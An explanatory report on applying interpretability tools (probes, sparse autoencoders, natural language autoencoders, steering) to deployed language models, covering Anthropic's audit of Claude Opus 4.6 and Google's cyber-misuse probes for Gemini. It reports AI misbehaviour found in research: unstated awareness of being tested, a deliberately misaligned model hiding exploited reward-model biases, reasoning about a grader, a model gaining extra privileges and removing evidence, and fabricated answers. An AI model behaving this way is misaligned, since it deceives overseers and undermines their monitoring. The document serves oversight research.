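# Running interpretability tools on deployed language models, and what APIs reveal of a model's internal state

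## Where a model's internal state exists and who can read it

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer does. Its activations, also called hidden states or internal state, are the numbers the layers compute as they process text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations represent, and some of their tools detect things that never appear in a reply, such as a sign that the model is treating a conversation as a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts activations among four "oversight surfaces" where people can monitor an AI system. Another is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

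Suppose a bank answers customers' questions with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Its developer, Anthropic, keeps the weights and sells access through an API, which accepts and returns text. Anthropic inspected the model's activations before releasing it, and the bank's risk department would like to run the same inspection on the bank's own traffic. It cannot do this through the API, partly because of cost and engineering, but more because the bank does not control the machines that run the model.

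### From prompt to reply

A customer asks whether she can repay a loan early. The bank's application adds its own instructions before the question and sends the text to a data centre, where an "inference engine" (serving software, commonly the open-source vLLM) batches it with other requests. The software splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that the model uses each starting vector to compute a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. To update a token's vector, the model compares its query with the keys of the tokens around it and uses the resulting scores to weight each token's value. In OpenAI's example, "she sat by the river bank", the word "river" shifts the vector for "bank" towards water and away from finance.

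Each layer repeats this step, applies a further transformation, and outputs one vector per token. A run through all the layers is called a forward pass. In the simplest case, the first pass processes the whole prompt, and the last layer's vector at the final position is used to compute probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it, and runs another pass for it, repeating this until the reply is complete. The bank receives the chosen tokens as text, and some APIs also return the probabilities of a few likely alternatives.

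The rest of the internal state stays briefly in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, sometimes with a single token's vector split across several of them. Going by the dimensions in *The cognitive companion* (2026), Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model with downloadable weights, has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers per token at each layer. This comes to about 107,000 numbers for every token it reads or writes. Yu, Xiong and colleagues explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) that inference engines ration GPU memory tightly and write new results over old ones because spare memory lets them serve more requests at once.

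Some of a model's internal numbers never reach the GPU's main memory. The standard example is attention scores, the weights that each token places on the others. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) points out that the fast routine vLLM uses by default processes these scores in small blocks on the chip and keeps only their product with the value vectors. Much of this is done to save money. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which presents a plug-in for reading and changing internal states, notes that engines can cut costs significantly by disabling access that developers had while building the model.

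Keys and values last longer than the rest of the internal state. Later tokens need them, so the engine holds them in the KV cache while it writes the reply. Providers often keep them after that so that a later request with the same opening doesn't have to recompute them. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI sets a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes by default and offers 12 hours at a higher price. DeepInfra's *Prompt cache retention* lists guaranteed windows of five minutes or an hour. Part of the internal state from a bank's conversation can therefore remain for hours on hardware the bank doesn't control. OpenAI's customers see only a count of cached tokens and a smaller bill.

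vLLM has had a built-in feature for saving a model's activations since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms writes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that most deployments have no use for it. An 8,000-token text, read at only four layers of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, produces 268 megabytes of data. This is too much to send in a reply, so vLLM saves the data to a file on the server and returns the file's location. According to vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, whoever launches the server chooses the layers and the storage folder. A client can request activations for the generated tokens as well as the prompt, but can't read them without access to the server's disk.

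*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) recovers discarded activations by feeding each saved prompt and response back through the same model in a single forward pass. The thesis found small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and Transformers, the software library used for the replay, so the recovered activations are not exact copies. Still, anyone with the weights and the full text can inspect a conversation this way weeks later. The bank has its logs but not the weights. With OpenAI's models, it would also lack part of the text, because OpenAI places its own hidden system message before the customer's instructions.

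### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. The simplest kind takes the dot product *w·h* of a learned direction *w* and an activation *h*, and flags the text if the result passes a threshold. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model's three neurons average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats, and that direction becomes the cat probe. The probe may fail on kinds of cat text that the examples left out.

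A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation using a few features from a dictionary that has many times more features than the activation has dimensions. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, but the names can mislead. For example, Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that could also fire on text with no logical connection to religion.

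Anthropic's newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) combine two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. Their NLAs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the descriptions sometimes include details that are plainly false about the text.

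Steering changes an activation while the model runs, usually by adding a vector to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Opus 4.6 would normally finish with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The edit worked roughly half the time. Tools that only read activations can run on a replay of a stored conversation, but steering has to happen before the model produces the next token.

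### Who controls the machine

Four parties are involved in deploying or examining a language model. The provider trains a closed model and serves it through its own API or a cloud company. A host serves open-weight models, which it didn't train and whose weights anyone can download. The operator is a business, such as a bank, that puts a model into a product. The outside evaluator is a researcher, auditor or public body that examines a model it neither built nor sells.

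| Party | Holds the weights | Can add code to the serving software | Sees internal readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes, on machines it operates | Yes, if it runs the tools |
| Host | Yes, a downloaded copy | Yes | Yes, if it runs the tools |
| Operator using an API | No | No | Only what the provider or host returns |
| Operator running an open-weight model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it runs the tools |
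| Outside evaluator | Open-weight models only, unless a provider agrees to more | On its own machines, or by agreement | On its own machines, or by agreement |

Cloud companies complicate the first row. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many firms' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, the models run in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and model providers cannot enter, and AWS copies the provider's inference software into them. A probe could run there only if it came with that software or AWS added it, and the provider would receive a score only if AWS passed it on. However, customers can use certain models only in a mode that lets AWS keep their inference data and share it with the provider, according to AWS's *Data retention* documentation.

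Microsoft's cloud has a different arrangement for Claude. The model runs on Azure, but "Anthropic operates the inference", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. If two banks buy closed models through different clouds, different companies may therefore control the software that handles the activations, but neither bank controls it.

### Whether a method can run, whether anyone runs it, and who gets the result

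A provider may not be using a method even if it has been shown to be fast enough for live traffic, and a provider that does use it may tell customers nothing about the readings. The bank needs an answer on each point, and the answers differ between tools.

Probes and steering now seem to slow inference only slightly. Blum and colleagues built a system, OrigaMI, that compiles such tools into vLLM's execution path, and tested nine methods on open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.84 per cent on average. The research libraries used for most interpretability work are far slower. Steering a single layer lengthened the delay between tokens by 154 per cent in NNsight and by 443 per cent in TransformerLens. Much of the difference arises because those libraries break an optimisation that lets the GPU replay a whole forward pass without waiting for the CPU.

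SAEs add more overhead. In the same tests, an SAE on one layer increased the delay between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1 per cent, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8 per cent. They also leave less memory for the KV cache. With five SAEs loaded on a 70-billion-parameter model, the server handled about 35 requests at a time, compared with about 50 after unloading them. All these figures measure speed. Where no published steering vector existed, the team used random ones, which are adequate for timing but can't show whether a method detects what it should.

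Copying raw activations out of the GPU adds overhead separate from that of computing a score on them. Yu and colleagues wrote a library that copies them in the background, and exporting the hidden states of every layer slowed moderate online serving by about 6 per cent. When they switched on all 325 collection points, including attention patterns, in a test that only processed prompts, the link between GPU and main memory saturated and the overhead passed 570 per cent. Exporting everything for a bank would therefore be very expensive, while one probe score per reply would add only a few bytes.

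According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to run over every token of a long transcript. A thousand-token conversation would require several hundred thousand tokens of description for one layer. So even with the weights, the bank could not repeat this part of the Opus 4.6 audit on all its traffic, but it could run NLAs on a sample. Anthropic has applied NLAs to real Claude conversations from users who had agreed to let it train on their data, so deployed use can be inspected without the tool having to keep pace with live replies.

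Providers run some of the interpretability tools that need less compute. Google has put misuse-detection probes into the public version of Gemini. Anthropic has evaluated a cascade of probes on production traffic, where the probes that need more compute run only on suspicious requests. These systems serve the provider's purposes. A bank that uses the model may well want to know when a reply misstates the terms of a loan, but a misuse probe would not detect that.

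Access has changed least for operators. Commercial APIs show neither activations nor the gradients that researchers use to trace causes inside a model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes this as confining most outside work on the largest models to inputs and outputs. A provider could score every request the bank sends without showing the bank any of the scores. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read both activations and gradients, and can use tools that the model's developer never used. Anthropic has released code for training NLAs, along with finished NLAs for several open models, so such an operator can try the method from the Opus 4.6 audit on an open model.

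Engineering alone does not explain why a closed-model customer gets no score. OrigaMI can apply different tools to different requests within one batch, and it turns a tool on or off in microseconds, whereas restarting the server took 28 seconds or more. A provider with similar software could run an extra probe for the bank without applying it to other customers' requests. Letting the bank install its own probe would be harder. Blum and colleagues write that a production system would need strict memory isolation between tools and safety checks on custom code, both of which their prototype lacks. These protections matter when the bank's requests share a batch with other customers' requests.

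## Anthropic's internal-state audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release

Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release without the restrictions a bank faces. Its researchers had the weights, earlier checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and the training data, and they could rerun any conversation. One of their tools, the NLA, produced descriptions that suggested what the model might be doing, and the researchers used the rest of their access to check those suggestions.

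### Training an NLA

An NLA starts from copies of the model under study. Researchers run large amounts of text through the original, which stays frozen, and collect activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up. One copy becomes the verbalizer. Researchers prompt it to describe a vector, inserting the activation at a marked spot in the prompt in place of a token's starting vector, and it generates the description as it would any other text. Another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, becomes the reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation.

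At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, since it has never processed a mid-layer activation in place of a token. To give both copies a better starting point, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

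After the warm start, the verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning. For an activation *h*, it writes a description *z*, the reconstructor returns an estimate AR(*z*), and the verbalizer receives the reward −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖². This makes descriptions that lead to closer estimates more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time, by regression on the same pairs of descriptions and activations. The team measures progress as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The warm start alone reaches 0.3 to 0.4.

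This reward does not favour true statements, or even readable ones. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up. A penalty for straying from its starting point helps keep the verbalizer's output in English. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

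### From a description to a cause

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

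This made the team suspect that someone had translated a training prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They later found training data that matched. The team got the hypothesis from the NLA, but the evidence for it came from the training data, which no outside customer could have searched.

In another case, closer to a bank's concerns, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output and reported a different result. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91", active while the model read the question,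 contributed more to the model's answer than the feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead. This is an interpretation, and a less careful reader might have reported that the model was deceptive. The team generally trusts themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than any single statement, and recurring claims about the input were more often true when the researchers checked them.

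### Unstated awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts the model in a simulated company, where it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it will treat a bank's customers.

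To measure this, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated a description for each, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They flagged the transcript if at least one description did. According to Anthropic, this method found signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. It found them 26 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent of the time in real claude.ai conversations.

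Nobody can directly check how the model interpreted the situation, so the team changed conditions that should affect its interpretation. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness of being evaluated fell or stayed level in all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

They also used steering vectors from the Opus 4.6 audit itself. To build one, the auditors took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Adding the vector at every layer pushes the model towards treating its situation as a test, and subtracting it pushes the other way. The auditors had subtracted the vector at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations to see how the model behaves when the signal is weaker. In six of the nine, the model showed almost no awareness of being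 tested even before steering. In the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both the awareness the model voiced and the awareness the NLA measured.

The steering result is the less persuasive check, because an NLA could detect a vector that researchers inject and still misread what the model computes on its own. The percentages don't estimate the model's confidence, and the rule of one positive in 50 is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, because the statement took up a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long and the random sample mostly missed it.

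### The auditing benchmark

The language and calculator cases began with behaviour that researchers had already noticed. To test whether NLAs help find a hidden cause, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately misaligned. Researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. They then taught it to act on 47 of those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this.

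An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with NLAs succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, while agents that had other interpretability tools but no NLAs succeeded in under 3 per cent. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

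Even with NLAs, the agents failed in at least 85 per cent of runs, although the set-up was favourable. The team read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way up, included individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Agents with NLAs also did not find significantly more odd behaviours. When agents could search only the early training documents, they found the fictitious paper almost at once, and NLAs did not improve their results.

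### Whether the descriptions come from the model

A verbalizer is itself a language model with its own knowledge. It might recover the input text from the activation and comment on that text, or fill in missing details from memory. If an NLA description mentions SWE-bench, the model that recognised the benchmark could be either Opus 4.6 or the verbalizer.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this worry on two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a model without training it for the task, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model that saw only the input text answered 64 per cent correctly. LIT, working from activations, also scored 64 per cent, and Patchscopes scored 38.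 When the team trained a model to rebuild the input from the activations and answered the questions from the rebuilt text, the results mostly matched those of the two methods.

In their most telling experiment, they trained a target model on biographies of invented people that the verbalizer had never seen, then had the verbalizer answer questions about those people from the target's activations. When the attributes were fully invented, both methods scored zero. In a follow-up, they also trained the LIT verbalizer on biographies from the same invented world. It still scored zero, while a linear probe reached 25 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing, so the activations did contain some of the information that the verbalizers failed to report.

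The objection is weaker for NLAs than for these methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbalizer receives one activation and never sees the transcript, so it has less material for inferences of its own. A description of under 500 tokens also can't reproduce the longer texts used in training, although descriptions do sometimes quote from them. The team also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behavior. In a toy task where the system prompt rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 gave even answers to users who had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and turned the edit into a steering vector, which made odd answers much more common. This shows that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a vector that changes the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate,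 and the team concedes that a verbalizer could infer things the activation does not encode.

The benchmark does not settle the question either. The researchers built its NLA from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's own weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious Oxford paper. A description that names the paper therefore does not prove that the activation encoded it at that moment. This may not matter much to an auditor, since the model has the knowledge either way.

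Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner control in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took fine-tuned copies of four open models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and read them with verbalizers trained only on the original versions. Every copy received the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words. The right word appeared in the descriptions at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another model's word at 2.8 per cent at most, a difference that neither the prompts nor what the verbalizers had memorized can explain.

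Specific details in NLA descriptions remain doubtful. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still explain wrongly what the activation does. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made a clear difference to the reconstruction, a figure Dingeto calls a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether a reconstructor could distinguish a true description from one with a single false claim. It identified the true one 60.2 per cent of the time in 35 trials, which is within two standard errors of chance. When the alternative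 described an unrelated conversation, it identified the true one in all 320 comparisons. NLAs seem better at conveying what an activation is broadly about than at getting each fact right.

Descriptions also do poorly at explaining why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent could also consult NLAs, SAE features, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these made the agent's predictions better than they were with the transcript alone, for either of the two open models tested. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters. An operator can run that kind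 of experiment through an ordinary API, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one to two dollars.

### What each method would need on live traffic

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a system and then removed the evidence. NLAs described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases, Anthropic chose the transcripts and had time to study them. A service that answers customers has neither advantage, and how much that matters depends on the method.

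| What live use would need | Methods | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| A reading from the existing forward pass | Probes, SAE features | A little extra arithmetic while the model runs |
| Extra model calls | NLAs, activation oracles | A second model generates text, live or later |
| An altered run | Steering | The customer's reply changes, or the server generates a second one |
| Comparison with another checkpoint | Descriptions of activation differences | Someone must hold and run both versions |
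| Human interpretation | Attribution graphs, tracing a behaviour to training data | A researcher investigates selected cases |

Some work belongs in more than one row. Measuring test awareness took 50 descriptions per transcript and a grader for each, and two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand to confirm that the grader was reliable. Steering is easy to put in the wrong row because adding a vector takes so little compute. In an audit, testers have to generate both the altered reply and the normal one to compare them. On a live service, the operator would either generate two replies or send customers the altered one.

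An operator that fine-tunes an open model could compare checkpoints to see what else has changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on the secret-word models. Describing the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations recovered the hidden word for most of them. The existing NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining, though reconstruction was noticeably worse for the largest model. A customer using a closed model through an API can't make this comparison, because the provider holds both versions.

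### Reading part of a reply

If a bank's assistant writes a reply of 1,000 tokens and an NLA produces 100 words of description for each activation, reading every token at one layer means generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, to check a reply of two or three pages. The figure of 100 words is realistic because the released verbalizers for open models average 130 tokens per description, according to Torrielli and colleagues.

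False alarms also become more likely as more descriptions are checked. Suppose one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, independently of the others, and a single mention is enough to flag a reply. Checking 50 descriptions per reply would flag about 5 per cent of harmless replies, and checking all 1,000 would flag about 63 per cent.

Reading 50 of the 1,000 tokens cuts the text to 5,000 words, but random picks would often miss a threat. In three of the four datasets that Torrielli and colleagues used, between 1.3 and 30 per cent of positions gave a description relevant to the threat. The team trained a simple ranker that uses the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply, and doesn't need a forward pass. On three datasets, explaining the top 5 per cent of positions kept 95.8 per cent of the success rate of explaining all of them.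 However, they trained the ranker on descriptions already labelled for the threat in question, and each dataset puts that threat in a fixed part of the conversation. A bank's traffic would be less regular, and nobody would have labelled examples of a problem that had not yet come up.

Averaging activations also reduces the number of descriptions needed. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to describe the mean of up to 256 neighbouring activations. With windows of 64 tokens, the hypothetical reply would need 16 descriptions, or 1,600 words. When the task was to recover secret words, wider windows made this harder because the signal was concentrated at the start of the reply.

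For fabricated information, wider windows helped until they extended past the fabricated passage. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it could not complete, such as looking up a status with a broken tool, and kept the cases where it invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". About 1 per cent of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm. A bank would want to catch similar fabrications, but the researchers knew where each one was and sampled 48 descriptions there. Results also varied so much between training runs that they did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA.

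A live system would have to choose which tokens to examine on its own. A probe could score every token as the model writes and save the activations around any high score. An NLA could later describe those activations for a person to read, and the compute needed would depend on how often the probe fires. The activations would have to come from the right tokens, though. On the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even tokens right next to the model's open statement of suspicion gave descriptions that showed no sign of suspicion.

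## Google's probes on live Gemini traffic

Google runs probes on live Gemini traffic to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind present the research behind this deployment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on kinds of prompts not in the training data.

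Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests look much like legitimate ones. A bank's security staff might ask a model to find weaknesses in the bank's own code, and a thief might ask the same about stolen code. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár and colleagues consider current training too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

### Why a probe costs little to run

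A second language model can screen requests by reading each one. If it is as capable as the first, this can double the cost of serving. Long prompts are especially expensive because the second model has to process every token again.

A probe avoids this by using activations that the first model has already computed. For a prompt of *n* tokens, let *x*ⱼ be the activation at token *j*, taken from a layer halfway through the model. The simplest probe in the study computes a score for each token and averages them:

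*f* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Training adjusts the direction *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*f* + *b*) is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless prompts. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The system flags a prompt if σ(*f* + *b*) is above a threshold τ. Because the probe uses only the prompt's activations, Google can intervene before Gemini starts its reply.

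A linear probe adds one multiplication per token for each number in the activation. A hypothetical model with 10 billion weights and 4,000 numbers per token at each layer needs about 10 billion multiplications to process a token, and the probe adds 4,000. Google's more complex probes first put each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. This raises the extra work to about 410,000 multiplications, or about one for every 24,000 the model does. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

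These figures cover only the running cost. Google also has to label examples, connect the probe to its serving software, and retrain the probe for each new model, since activations differ between models.

### How an attack gets lost in a long prompt

Averaging works badly when the harmful part of a prompt is short. Suppose one token scores 10 and all the others score zero. The mean is 1 in a prompt of 10 tokens but 0.001 in a prompt of 10,000. A threshold low enough to catch the second prompt would also flag many harmless ones. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a programmer may well fill much of that space with code. On prompts close to this limit, the linear probe missed 99.13 per cent of attacks.

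An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The small network turns each activation into a vector *y*ⱼ. A learned vector *q* then determines the token's weight, and another learned vector, *v*, determines its score:

*f* = Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ)(*v* · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ)

A probe can have several such pairs of vectors, known as heads, and add up their results. The weighting helps, but in a very long prompt the ordinary tokens can still outweigh a harmful one. If a harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it carries half the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only about 0.1 per cent in a prompt of 900,000. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88 per cent of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. It therefore flagged too little, although Kramár and colleagues describe its problem with long prompts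 as flagging too much.

Their first alternative, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum when the probe is in use. For each head *h*, it takes the highest-scoring token and ignores the rest:

*f* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

With one head, the token that scores 10 now gives a result of 10 whether the prompt has 10 tokens or 10,000. A probe trained and run this way missed only 0.4 per cent of long attacks, but it flagged 7.76 per cent of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.3 per cent of harmless short ones. As with NLA descriptions, taking more readings produces more false alarms. If one ordinary token in a million scored highly by accident, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59 per cent chance.

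For its further experiments, the team chose a rolling-window probe, a compromise between averaging the token scores and taking their maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest. With equal weights, a single token that scores 10 among zeros gives a result of 1, however long the prompt is, while ten neighbouring tokens that each score 10 give a result of 10. A harmful sentence therefore counts for more than one odd token. The probe missed 3.03 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.23 per cent of harmless long prompts.

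The software can run all of these probes without storing a whole prompt's activations. For each head of an attention probe, it can keep a running average and a running total of the weights, and update both as each token arrives. For a rolling-window probe, it needs only the latest 10 tokens' weights and scores and the highest average so far. Computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length, but the extra memory stays constant.

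The team also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 designs and arrived at a version of MultiMax on its own. Its best design performed about as well as the rolling-window probe. But the search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so the result is weaker evidence that a probe can learn from short prompts alone.

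### Testing on unfamiliar prompts

The final training mixture contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless short prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several messages. Security experts had labelled the short attacks. The team set the probes' thresholds on a separate validation set and measured errors on a third set. The sets had no prompts in common.

The training, validation and test sets also contained different kinds of prompts, to imitate the distribution shift that occurs in deployment. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product. The harmless validation and test prompts came from another, with non-coding prompts used for validation and coding prompts for testing. None of the training prompts was long.

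To make the long test prompts, the team surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their requests also appeared in the training data, leaving 436. These prompts are a good test of whether a probe can find a short request in a mass of code, but they don't test whether it can detect a purpose spread across many files, as might happen in a real user's long prompt.

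Because attacks are rare, Google treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as the most serious kind of error. If 10 out of about 100,000 short requests were attacks, the rolling-window probe would catch about nine of them and flag 700 harmless requests, at the error rates in the study. The team therefore chose a threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. The team trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

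The table gives results for the main designs and for three Gemini models that the team prompted to classify the same requests. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 2.21 |
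| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 2.38 |
| Best AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.72 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 2.53 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.76 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 6.18 |

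The weighted error is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't measure the share of live requests that a classifier would get wrong, and it depends heavily on the weights. Kramár and colleagues write twice that their probes outperform the language models, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower errors here than any probe. The probes do outperform the models under the team's earlier weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The rolling-window probe then had an error of 0.88 per cent, compared with 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. The team abandoned that weighting because it led to very high rates of missed attacks.

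The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that the best probes perform almost as well as the larger Gemini models at a tiny fraction of the cost. The comparison also doesn't include a language model trained specifically to detect cyber misuse, which might do better than a general model following instructions. The team tried eight other prompts for the Gemini classifiers, but none was clearly better.

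The leading probes perform too similarly to rank. When the team resampled its training runs, the rolling-window probe beat the best AlphaEvolve design 51 per cent of the time. It beat the attention probe trained on short prompts more than 99.6 per cent of the time and the linear probe every time. Design also mattered much more than a lucky starting point. Switching from the linear probe to the best design cut the error of a typical training run from 6.4 to 2.5 per cent, while choosing the best of 100 runs cut error by 0.8 percentage points on average.

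The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, and they cover different kinds of uncertainty. The probes' intervals show how much the error might change with another 100 training runs, while the language models' intervals show how much it might change with another sample of test prompts. The probes' results were also subject to sampling error, but their intervals exclude it. This matters most for the smallest test sets. Every published error rate for harmless multi-message conversations about security is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them. If so, one more mistake would move the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

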